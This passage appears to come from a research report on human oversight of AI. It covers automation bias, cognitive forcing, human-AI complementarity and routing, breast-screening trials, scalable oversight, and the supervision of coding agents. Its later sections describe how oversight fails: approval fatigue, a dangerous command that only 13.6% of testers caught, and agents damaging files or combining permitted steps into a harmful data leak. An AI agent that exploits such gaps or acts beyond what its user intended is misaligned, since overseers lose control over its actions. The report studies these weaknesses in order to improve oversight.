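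Experts can also hold on to their own view when they should give it up. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists read 200 heart ultrasounds, half of which showed severe aortic stenosis, a dangerous narrowing of a heart valve. Without help, they misdiagnosed 20.6% of the severe cases. With help from an AI that gave every severe case a high probability of being severe, their misdiagnosis rate fell only slightly. Most of their errors were in "low-gradient" cases, where the pressure difference across the valve is smaller than doctors expect in severe disease. They kept making these errors with the AI's help, probably because they trusted the reassuring pressure measurement.

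People may also respond to a system's mistakes by rejecting it altogether. Barot describes experiments in which participants who had watched an algorithm make errors preferred human forecasts, even when the human forecaster made up to twice as many errors. An overseer who reacts this way has noticed the system's mistakes, but most of the answers she rejects will be good.

### Errors that staff caught and overrides that did harm

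In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare staff decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. A tool gives them a score for how likely the child is to be removed from home within two years. Green cites an evaluation by De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020), which found that staff overrode many of the tool's errors. This is more encouraging than the laboratory results because it comes from people doing their ordinary work. Staff may have caught these errors because they also have the report about the family, which gives them information independent of the tool to check the score against.

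American judges also override algorithms often, but with worse results. In several jurisdictions, judges frequently detained defendants whom a risk assessment had recommended for release. Green also cites evidence that judges often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score, and that introducing the scores therefore widened racial gaps in pretrial detention.

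Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so it is hard to prove that any particular detention was a mistake. A judge may also know something that the score leaves out. But that knowledge could explain the whole pattern only if it were consistently less favourable to Black defendants, and the oversight policies provide no evidence that it is.

A laboratory experiment on the same kind of decision, described by Barot, supports the less charitable reading. Participants who predicted reoffending with the help of a risk score made worse predictions than the algorithm alone, could not judge their own accuracy or the algorithm's, and made the algorithm's bias worse. An override can therefore satisfy a law that requires human discretion while adding to the unfairness that lawmakers wanted people to correct. Deployers who count overrides should also record who benefits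 from them.

### Forming a view before seeing the AI's

If people accept bad advice because they don't think about it, a designer can try to make them think, an approach researchers call cognitive forcing. For instance, the overseer may have to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, or start without some of the information.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three forcing designs, which reduced overreliance compared with showing explanations alone. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The designs also helped people more if they had a high "need for cognition", meaning that they like effortful thinking, so a deployer can't assume that everyone on a team of overseers will benefit.

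Later results are mixed. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice on 373 people who judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases, especially those with a low need for cognition. Forming a view first helped the people who priced New York flats, but not the participants in the heart-sound trial.

These results make sense if forcing people to form a view first only helps them use what they already know. It gives a participant the chance to notice that a flat with three bathrooms and one bedroom is odd. But it can't supply knowledge she lacks or make her trust her own answer over that of a machine she believes to be 96% accurate.

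Withholding part of an explanation can also make errors harder to catch. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) reports two experiments, in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Some saw only part of the explanation for the AI's suggestion and had to work out the rest. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw no explanation, but more than people who saw the full one. In tasks like these, a full explanation can make a suggestion easy to check, since anyone can add up the distances along a path, and hiding part of the explanation makes checking harder.

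People also have to tolerate the extra effort. In Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, the researcher Riva expects doctors and lawyers to tolerate it better than consumers, who typically abandon systems that demand it. An employee can't abandon a system her employer requires, but she can meet its requirements without thinking, by entering "normal" for every scan and changing her answer when the AI disagrees.

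Checking takes longer if the reviewer forms her own view before seeing the tool's answer. In the invented example of 1,000 head scans, the radiologist needed four and a half hours to check the tool's flags. Reading all 1,000 scans first would take her about 33 hours, which removes the reason for buying the tool. If she read only the flagged scans, she would already know the tool's answer for each one. The hospital could mix the 135 flagged scans with as many unflagged ones and hide the flags until she has answered. This would take nine hours and give her a chance to find some of the missed bleeds.

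### Warnings, training and time

Warning people takes much less effort. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in a medical setting, which found that people were less likely to adopt an AI's bias if they had been told about its errors and biases. This result is useful, especially because the physicians in the heart-sound trial had been told something closer to the opposite.

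But a warning can also make people more suspicious without making them better judges. Barot describes an experiment in which clinicians chose treatments for fictitious psychiatric patients after seeing a system's recommendations. Clinicians who knew such systems better were less likely to follow the recommendations, whether right or wrong. Someone who rejects more of both will catch more errors but also reject more correct advice, and with a good system the losses can easily outweigh the gains. A warning that names the cases where the system fails, as with the X-ray tool and metal implants, avoids this because it gives the overseer no reason to doubt the system's other advice.

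Physicians trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in which all participants had received such training and could choose whether to consult a language model. Physicians whose model gave error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, while those whose model's advice contained errors scored about 14 percentage points lower. Because everyone was trained, the trial doesn't measure how much the training helped, and untrained physicians might have lost more. It does show that deployers can't rely on training alone to solve the problem. Green reaches a similar conclusion from older research, in which training reduced some aspects of automation bias but did not eliminate it.

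The evidence for limiting workload is mostly indirect. Barot notes that people who have very little time to decide follow an algorithm's suggestions closely to save mental effort. The law students who had ten minutes to review each debt case caught most of their assistant's mistakes. Capping caseloads therefore seems a sensible condition for oversight, but time alone isn't enough. The physicians who assessed heart sounds could replay each recording as often as they liked, and most of them still didn't notice that the tool had failed.

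Some faults are easier to see across many cases than in one, as with the AI that scored job interviews. If a tool's accuracy falls from 96% to 60%, a technician who compares its last 20 answers with confirmed diagnoses will find about eight errors instead of one. Schlicker and colleagues therefore suggest that hospitals and developers, who don't have a patient waiting, should share the job of looking for such faults.

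### Whether long use erodes skill

If doctors lose unused skills as Bainbridge's plant operators did, oversight will get worse the longer a hospital relies on a tool, even if the doctors were excellent at first.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for growths such as adenomas, which can turn into cancer. Some clinics use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that experienced Polish doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced it. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. This matters because patients whose doctors find more adenomas are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. But the study was observational, so other changes between the two periods could explain some or all of the difference.

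*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres, as a stand-in for adenomas.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
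|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. After allowing for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant gain or loss of skill in either group between the first phase and the last. Among the experienced doctors, three found fewer growths than before and three found more.

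This is less reassuring than it looks. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large as the Polish one. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The inexperienced doctors were also still learning, and an average of about a year and a half passed between the first and last phases, so ordinary progress could have hidden a loss.

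Both studies could also be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their work without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once the AI is gone. They also cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when the AI was on. A doctor used to waiting for the AI's marker may search less carefully on days when the AI is off, then return to the old habit after a few months without it.

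A temporary effect would still matter for oversight. If the tool fails, the patient depends on how well the doctor can search at that moment, even if her skill would recover after months without the tool.

Neither study can show what happens over a career. Each Norwegian doctor performed between 69 and 312 colonoscopies with AI, far fewer than in years of daily use. Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline, though doctors may have improved for other reasons in that time. Finding growths is only one kind of skill, and a doctor who performs every colonoscopy herself gets far more practice than someone who only approves an AI's prescriptions.

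Having people form their own view first might protect their skills by making them practise. Schlicker and colleagues raise this possibility, but their trial was too short to test it. If the method does protect skills, a hospital willing to spend the extra time could have good reason to use it, even if it doesn't immediately catch more errors.

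## When people and AI together decide better than either alone

A person and an AI achieve complementarity when they make better decisions together than the better of them would make alone. Researchers use "augmentation" for the weaker result, in which people do better with the AI than without it. Suppose a radiologist is right 80% of the time alone and 88% of the time with an AI tool that is right 92% of the time by itself. The tool improves her decisions, but using the tool alone would produce fewer errors, so this is augmentation without complementarity.

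### The most that a combination can achieve

A person and an AI can correct each other only if they make different mistakes. If each is right in 90% of cases and they fail on the same ones, choosing between their answers can't raise accuracy above 90%. If they never fail on the same case, someone who always knew which one to believe would be right every time.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured how much human and AI mistakes overlap on tasks that resemble the oversight of AI systems. Its 3,957 questions came from eight datasets and asked, for example, whether an AI was being deceptive or whether a robot's plan was safe. The study collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people, some with an AI's help and some without. At least three people answered each question in each condition, and the most common answer counted as the group's. The table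 compares Anthropic's Claude Sonnet with the groups that had no AI help.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

A perfect router would pick the right answer whenever either side had it, so it would fail only on the 22.0% of questions that both got wrong. Its accuracy is that of the AI plus the share of questions that only the people got right, which Shi and colleagues call the opportunity, $\Omega$:

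$$P(\text{AI right}) + \Omega = 65.3\% + 12.7\% = 78.0\%$$

They call the share that only the AI got right the risk, $R$, because handing those questions to people would turn right answers into wrong ones. Any router can beat the better of the two sources by at most the smaller of $\Omega$ and $R$, here 12.7 points.

A real router will make mistakes of its own. If it gives people a share $s$ of the questions that only they get right and a share $t$ of those that only the AI gets right, its gain over the AI alone is

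$$12.7s - 15.5t$$

percentage points. To gain anything, it has to be at least 1.22 times as likely to hand over a question of the first kind as one of the second. A radiologist's overrides have to meet the same kind of condition.

If the mistakes of people and AI were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 13% of the questions ($0.375 \times 0.347$). Both were actually wrong on 22%, which suggests that some questions are hard for everyone. People were still a better partner for the AI than a second AI would have been, because the correlation between errors was 0.41 for people and an AI, but 0.60 for Sonnet and Google's Gemini.

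These figures probably exaggerate how much people can add to an AI's work in general, because Shi and colleagues looked for tasks on which a test model scored below 70%. They rejected several that AI had nearly mastered, including finding backdoors in programs, on which the model scored 95.8%.

### How help can lower the ceiling

Shi and colleagues tried two ways of helping people answer questions. In one, Sonnet suggested its three likeliest answers in random order, with a short reason for each, and the person chose. In the other, Gemini split the question into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident about, and left the rest to the person.

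Sonnet's suggestions hardly changed people's overall accuracy, which went from 62.5% to 61.7%. But their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the questions Sonnet got wrong, and rose by 7.3 points on the others. The share of all questions that only people got right therefore fell from 12.7% to about 7.1% ($0.206 \times 34.7\%$), which lowers the highest accuracy that people and Sonnet could reach together from 78.0% to about 72.4%. People with suggestions were thus much less useful for correcting Sonnet than people without them. With Gemini's subtasks, people's overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but their accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

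Shi and colleagues had hoped that seeing alternatives would help people recognise a wrong first choice, but it rarely did. On one set of questions about deception, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong and another of its suggestions was right, only 11% of the people who picked a suggestion picked the right one. The subtasks often left people little to do. In a dataset about cultural knowledge, for example, Gemini filled in 96% of them. Help also lowered people's accuracy at recognising dangerous robot plans, from 89.7% to 81.2% with suggestions and to 84.9% with subtasks.

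The groups contained different people, and the records don't show that the researchers assigned them at random, so some of these differences may not be due to the help. Unequal group sizes can also distort such comparisons. Until the researchers removed the extra answers, one dataset had more than seven unassisted answers per question but only about three assisted ones. This made unassisted people look better, because larger groups vote more accurately.

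### What hundreds of experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the best-known summary of earlier research, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare results across tasks, it used Hedges' $g$, the difference between two average scores divided by how widely individual scores vary. On average, people with AI did better than people alone ($g = 0.64$) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone ($g = -0.23$, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07).

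Results vary widely around averages like these. Where people alone were better than the AI, the combination beat both ($g = 0.46$), and where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI ($g = -0.54$). In one set of experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People classifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with its help. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55% alone and 69% with help, so they would have done better to copy the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

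The type of task mattered too. Combinations showed a loss when people chose from a fixed list of options ($g = -0.27$) and a gain when they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image ($g = 0.19$). The gain could be chance, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Creative tasks may be easier to divide, with the person supplying the idea and the AI doing the routine parts. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, a study of end-of-life care at one hospital, health professionals gave a high rating for medical validity to about 85% of the AI drafts that doctors had revised, compared with 65% of the texts doctors wrote alone and 53% of those the AI wrote alone.

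Most of the systems in the 2024 analysis were not generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 1,955 results from 420 papers and found much the same. People with AI beat people alone ($g = 0.53$), but in the 171 results that allowed the comparison, they did worse than the better of the two alone ($g = -0.35$). Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of the task, but this is only a correlation, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. AI agents did the searching, selection and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step.

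The experiments may understate what people can do, because few let them learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 result and found that most gave participants no feedback on whether they had been right. Studies that combined explanations with feedback tended to find that people and AI together did better than either alone, while those that gave explanations without feedback tended to find losses. This fits with how people learn when an AI is likely to be wrong, but the reanalysis compares different studies, so it can't show that feedback caused the difference.

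A human-AI combination can be worth using even when it performs worse than the AI alone. Where the law requires a person to decide, the useful comparison is with that person working unaided.

### Routing by confidence

People who see an AI's answer tend to repeat its errors, so a deployer can instead collect the AI's and the people's answers separately and let a rule choose between them. The simplest rule uses the AI's answer if its confidence reaches a threshold and the people's answer if not. To set the threshold, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answer each question 20 times and state its confidence each time. They took the most common answer and the average confidence stated with it. They used 40% of the questions to calibrate the confidence figures, adjusting them so that answers with a stated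 confidence of 80% are right about 80% of the time. On the same questions, they tried every threshold from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and kept the one that gave the best results. They then applied the rule to the remaining questions.

They also tried rules that considered people's confidence, such as choosing the answer given with more confidence. Routing was right 69.3% of the time, only slightly more often than the AI alone, at 68.9%. A perfect router would have gained 8.9 points, because the AI was wrong and people were right on 8.9% of all questions.

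Shi and colleagues tested 260 configurations, which differed in dataset, model, kind of help and confidence measure. On average, routing was 0.3 points less accurate than the better single source. The test favored routing, because for each configuration they counted whichever routing rule had done best on the test questions.

### Why calibrated confidence can miss errors

A router needs an AI's confidence to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and calibration doesn't guarantee this. An AI that is right 65% of the time and reports 65% confidence for every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong. Researchers measure how well confidence separates the two by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 50% if the confidence is useless. In the study by Shi and colleagues,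 it was 73% for Sonnet and 68% for Gemini. Agreement among the people who answered a question was an even weaker sign that they were right, at 64%. Recalibrating the confidence did not necessarily improve these percentages.

Even a router that could identify all of the AI's errors would not necessarily identify which ones people can correct. Sonnet got 34.7% of the questions wrong, and people also failed on about 63% of those (22.0% of all questions).

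An AI's calibrated confidence can also mislead a person who combines it with her own judgment. In an invented example, an AI uses scans to give 100 patients a 60% chance of having a disease and another 100 a 40% chance. Exactly 60 patients in the first group and 40 in the second have the disease.

| AI's estimate | Doctor's own view | Patients | Have the disease | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Worried | 80 | 56 | 70% |
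| 60% | Not worried | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| 40% | Worried | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| 40% | Not worried | 80 | 24 | 30% |

Among the patients the doctor is worried about, those with the lower AI estimate are more likely to be ill. This can happen because she has talked to the patients and the AI has not. If the estimate is 60%, she is usually worried about the same shadow on the scan that the AI picked up. If it is 40% and she is worried anyway, the patient has probably told her something serious. If treatment is worthwhile only when the chance of disease is above 75%, she should treat the patients she is worried about who have an estimate of 40% and not those with 60%, which hardly any doctor would think of doing.

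Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, describe the property that rules this out. The AI's confidence $b$ is aligned with the person's own confidence $h$ if the true probability never falls when either of them rises:

$$P(Y=1 \mid h, b) \leq P(Y=1 \mid h', b') \quad \text{whenever } h \leq h' \text{ and } b \leq b'$$

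Here $Y=1$ means that the patient has the disease. Under perfect alignment, the doctor's best policy needs only one cut-off on the AI's confidence for each level of her own. If she distinguishes five levels and the AI a hundred, she has to learn five cut-offs instead of the right decision for 500 combinations. Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that this can make learning faster, provided that she finds out whether each patient had the disease, which radiologists often don't.

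### Learning to defer and prediction sets

A confidence threshold considers only how likely the AI is to be wrong. Learning to defer, at its best, also considers how likely the person is to be right. Developers collect cases for which they know the AI's answer, the person's answer and the truth, and train a router $r(x)$ that gives case $x$ to the person ($r=1$) or keeps it for the AI ($r=0$). The training minimises the errors of the whole system:

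$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-r(x))\cdot \mathbf{1}\{\text{AI wrong}\} + r(x)\cdot \mathbf{1}\{\text{person wrong}\}\big]$$

An AI may be 60% likely to be right about a blurred X-ray when doctors correctly read half of such images. A rule that refers cases when the AI's confidence is below 70% would send this X-ray to a doctor, but a router trained to defer would leave it with the AI, which is more likely to be right. Developers can also train the AI and the router together, so that the AI concentrates on the cases that people find hard.

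The method needs many human answers, and it usually treats the person's skill as fixed. But if a hospital starts sending a doctor only the hardest cases, or showing her the AI's answer, her error rate may no longer match the training data. Shi and colleagues trained routers on records of who had been right, and these routers also beat the better single source in only some datasets.

With a prediction set, the person decides every case but can choose only from a shortlist. Eleni Straitouri, Manuel Gomez-Rodriguez and others have developed such systems. To build one for medical diagnosis, developers take past cases with known diagnoses and look up the probability the AI gave to the correct diagnosis in each. They then find the value that 95% of these probabilities meet or exceed. For a new patient, the system lists every diagnosis to which the AI gives at least that probability. As long as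 new patients resemble the past ones, about 95% of the lists will contain the correct diagnosis.

A short list protects the doctor from some of her own errors, but she cannot choose the correct diagnosis if the list leaves it out. Suppose she is right 80% of the time without help. If the list includes the correct diagnosis for 95% of patients and she then picks it 90% of the time, she will be right about 85.5% of them ($0.95 \times 0.9$). With a shorter list that includes it for only 85% of patients, she would be right about only 80.75%, even if she picked it 95% of the time. The designer therefore has to test how well people choose from lists of different lengths. Because the 95% is an average over all patients, a system could also reach it and still leave out the correct diagnosis for most patients with metal implants.

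### Choosing what to automate and what to show

A deployer can combine these ideas in too many ways to test every combination experimentally. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) show how to predict the best one from a single curve, $V(x)$. This is the probability that a person decides correctly after seeing a calibrated AI's estimate, $x$, of the probability that a statement is true. They call the curve a sufficient statistic because, under their assumptions, a designer needs no other information about how people behave.

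To estimate the curve, they had 1,501 people check 30 statements each in July 2024, with the assessment of OpenAI's GPT-4o and a link to a web search on the screen. The researchers then compared $V(x)$ with the accuracy of the AI alone, which is the larger of $x$ and $1-x$. Where the AI gave an 81% chance that a statement was true, people were right only about 79% of the time, so accepting the AI's answer would have been better. Where it gave 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so people should decide. The best policy lets the AI decide whenever its assessment is below 33% or above 69%.

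The curve bends upwards, which also means that people make better decisions on average when they see precise assessments rather than vague ones. A downward bend would mean that people do better with less information, for example because they stop making an effort when the AI seems sure. People did spend about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was at 50%, but this was not enough to change the conclusion.

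| Policy | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI | 67.3% |
| The AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's assessment | 73.5% |
| The AI decides when it is confident, and people decide the rest without its assessment | 74.8% |
| The AI decides when it is confident, and people decide the rest with its assessment | 75.1% |

In a second experiment with new participants, the results for all the policies Agarwal and colleagues tested were within 1.6 points of their predictions. Dividing the statements between people and AI was slightly better than using either alone, so this is a case of complementarity. Showing people the AI's assessments of the statements they had to decide added almost nothing, because those assessments were close to 50% and so contained little information.

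People lost accuracy here by giving the AI too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in what they had found out themselves. Of the statements participants rated as definitely false, 29% were true. This is compatible with the results of Shi and colleagues, since people can follow an AI too often when it is wrong and still not often enough when it is right.

The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on which cases the system withholds from them. Agarwal and colleagues point out that this assumption generally fails if people and the AI rely on the same evidence. It could also fail over time if people who receive only uncertain cases get tired or lose practice at easy ones.

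### Breast screening in Sweden

The most impressive field result comes from MASAI, a trial in the Swedish breast-screening programme. Normally two radiologists read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to this method or to one in which an AI first scored each mammogram for risk. Lower-risk mammograms went to one radiologist and higher-risk ones to two, and the AI also marked suspicious spots for them. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% of the mammograms in the AI group went to one radiologist.

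*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that radiologists working with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, while their reading work fell by 44%. Finding more cancers is not always better, since some would never have caused harm. A stricter test is how many cancers appear between screenings in women the radiologists had cleared.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents this as 12% fewer cancers, but the difference could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.41$). The trial does show that the AI group's rate was no more than 20% higher than the other group's, which was the limit the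 researchers had set. Screening with AI also caught a larger share of the cancers, 80.5% compared with 73.8%, without raising more false alarms.

So the hospitals got at least comparable results with little more than half the reading. The AI mostly determined how much human attention each mammogram got, but a radiologist still read every one. That limits the harm if the AI gives a low score to a woman with cancer, although a radiologist who knows the score may look less carefully.

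MASAI does not show that radiologists and AI together do better than either alone, because no group of women had their mammograms read only by the AI. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish trial that did test the AI alone, one radiologist with AI found about as many cancers as two radiologists (a ratio of 1.04), but so did the AI by itself (0.98). The case for keeping the radiologist would then have to rest on other benefits, such as fewer false alarms or protection if the AI fails.

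### When the AI is better than its overseers

As an AI improves, people have fewer errors left to correct. If it is right 98% of the time, even a perfect router can raise accuracy by at most two percentage points, and to do so it has to find the one case in fifty that the AI gets wrong. Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen to their fact-checking system if they replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. The best policy would still give people a substantial share of the statements, though much smaller than before. It would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone.

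Some early results seemed more hopeful. In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who could chat with a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. They suggested that questioning the model closely had helped. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) re-examined the transcripts and found that, on factual questions, people who ended up with the right answer had exchanged fewer messages with the model on average (4.5) than those who ended up with the wrong one (5.6). Those who sent no messages did best.

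Hard questions may take longer to discuss. But the pattern also fits a strategy in which people answer if they already know and otherwise accept the model's answer without checking it. Suppose someone knows 30% of the answers, and the model is right 70% of the time whether or not she knows the answer. This strategy makes her right 79% of the time ($0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.7$), better than either alone. The advantage disappears once the model can correctly answer every question she can, and she has never learned to tell when it is wrong. On a second task, about stories too long to read in the time allowed, Recchia and colleagues found no such pattern, as one would expect if few people knew the answers.

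One study tested whether people could check a model's answers on subjects they didn't know. In its main experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also got a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4. Participants were right 73% of the time with the list and 74% without it, so neither group did better than someone who accepted every GPT-4 answer.

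Doing research made people more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. Many took finding no contradiction as confirmation. The lists may have been part of the problem, since experts who reviewed those for the wrong answers thought only 39% of the points were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. A current model might write better lists than GPT-4, which is now old, but its errors would probably also be harder to find.

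The broader aim, called scalable or amplified oversight, is to use AI to help people judge AI that has more knowledge than they do. It rests on the hope that checking an answer can be easier than producing it, as it is for a proof in Lean. A second model might point out flaws in an answer, or two models might argue opposite sides while a person decides which is right. Debate works only if the truth is easier to argue for than a falsehood, and a person who already believes the model is usually right may not consider both sides fairly. Shi and colleagues' review of earlier work reports that a model trained to criticise answers improved people's performance, but the person and model together did no better than the model alone. It also reports that debate helped mainly when the debaters had information that the judge lacked.

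Breaking a question into smaller ones can also leave out what the original question was meant to find out. When Xu and colleagues split questions about deception into subtasks, the system answered none of the original questions correctly. They think the subtasks covered the conversation's topic but not whether the AI in it was acting deceptively. Shi and colleagues tried to prevent this by having the model explain how each subtask related to the original question.

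They consider evidence without a verdict a more promising starting point, since it helped Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers without making them do worse when the AI was wrong. But if a second AI selects the evidence, it may well have the same blind spots as the first, as the overlap between Sonnet's and Gemini's errors suggests. It would then leave out the passage that the person needed to see.

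## Overseeing agents that act in many steps

In most of the experiments so far, people judged one answer at a time. But an AI agent works towards a goal in many steps, such as opening files, running commands, sending messages and making payments. The person who sets the task usually has to supervise the agent too, and the steps come faster than she can read them.

A small early error can carry through to an agent's final answer. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a technology firm used a web-browsing agent to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. Checking the later steps would not have revealed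 the problem, because the arithmetic could be correct even with an estimated price.

Steps that are each acceptable can also cause harm in combination. Suppose an agent that prepares a staff newsletter opens the payroll file, summarises the month's costs and emails the result to everyone. It is allowed to read files, write summaries and send newsletters, so its user might approve all three requests. As *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out, the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. The user can't take the email back once it has gone out. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes asking only after an irreversible step as notification rather than control.

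### A readable record, a plan and a check on purpose

For an agent, interpretability mostly means a record that a person can read. Agents usually provide a long log of steps with summaries in between. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three shorter formats with 12 people: a flowchart of the steps, a text with citations, and a checklist of the task's requirements with a list of the agent's assumptions. People recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the checklist, though the tasks differed between formats. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable.

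The researchers then built an interface around requirements and assumptions and tested it on 12 people. Participants found errors faster than with the original log, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) offers useful terms for this difference: perceived oversight (how well people think they checked) and effective oversight (whether they found and fixed the defect).

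To be predictable, an agent must keep to a plan, but agents often have good reason to change their plans, for instance when a website is down. Participants in the first of these studies wanted to see clearly what had changed in a revised plan, which would be much quicker than rereading the whole plan.

To judge whether a step fits their intention, users need to know its purpose before the agent takes it. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, recommend that permission systems distinguish what an agent may do from what the user meant it to do. Current permission prompts often show neither the purpose of a step nor its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. A better prompt would describe what will change, which part of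 the task requires the change and whether it can be undone. A clarifying question at the start could make some of these prompts unnecessary.

### How developers supervise coding agents

Software developers were the first to use agents heavily. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in mid-2025, 12 of them at Microsoft. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it, occasionally watched it, and reviewed the result. They rarely watched closely, perhaps because they gave their agents small tasks that finished quickly.

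When reviewing, many developers assumed the agent had followed its announced plan. They also took passing tests as proof that the code was right, skimmed summaries for anything odd, and trusted the agent in areas they didn't know. One developer said he had reviewed every line of a feature he released and that they "looked legit", but he hadn't known the programming language a month earlier.

These shortcuts save a lot of time, and Dhanorkar and colleagues regard them as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. But an agent can depart from a good plan, and tests can't reveal faults that nobody wrote a test for. Trusting the agent in an area unfamiliar to the developer is riskier still, because the developer is least able to notice mistakes there.

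Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. Because these figures are self-reported, people probably review requests less carefully than they suggest. Most respondents (76.6%) said they checked more carefully when an agent requested permission to write or delete something or to gain extra privileges.

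Records of use are more reliable than surveys for learning how people oversee agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign of reflexive clicking, but the figure alone can't show that, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if 198 of 200 were harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, which suggests that they do engage with plans, although they may reject a plan because they prefer another design, not because they found an error.

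An experiment in the same report gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The catch rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers had no code of their own at stake, so people working on real projects may do better, but that probably doesn't fully explain such a low catch rate. The decline is what approval fatigue would predict, since people with approval fatigue stop paying attention to what they approve.

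Some users turn off approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the agent's actions were approved automatically.

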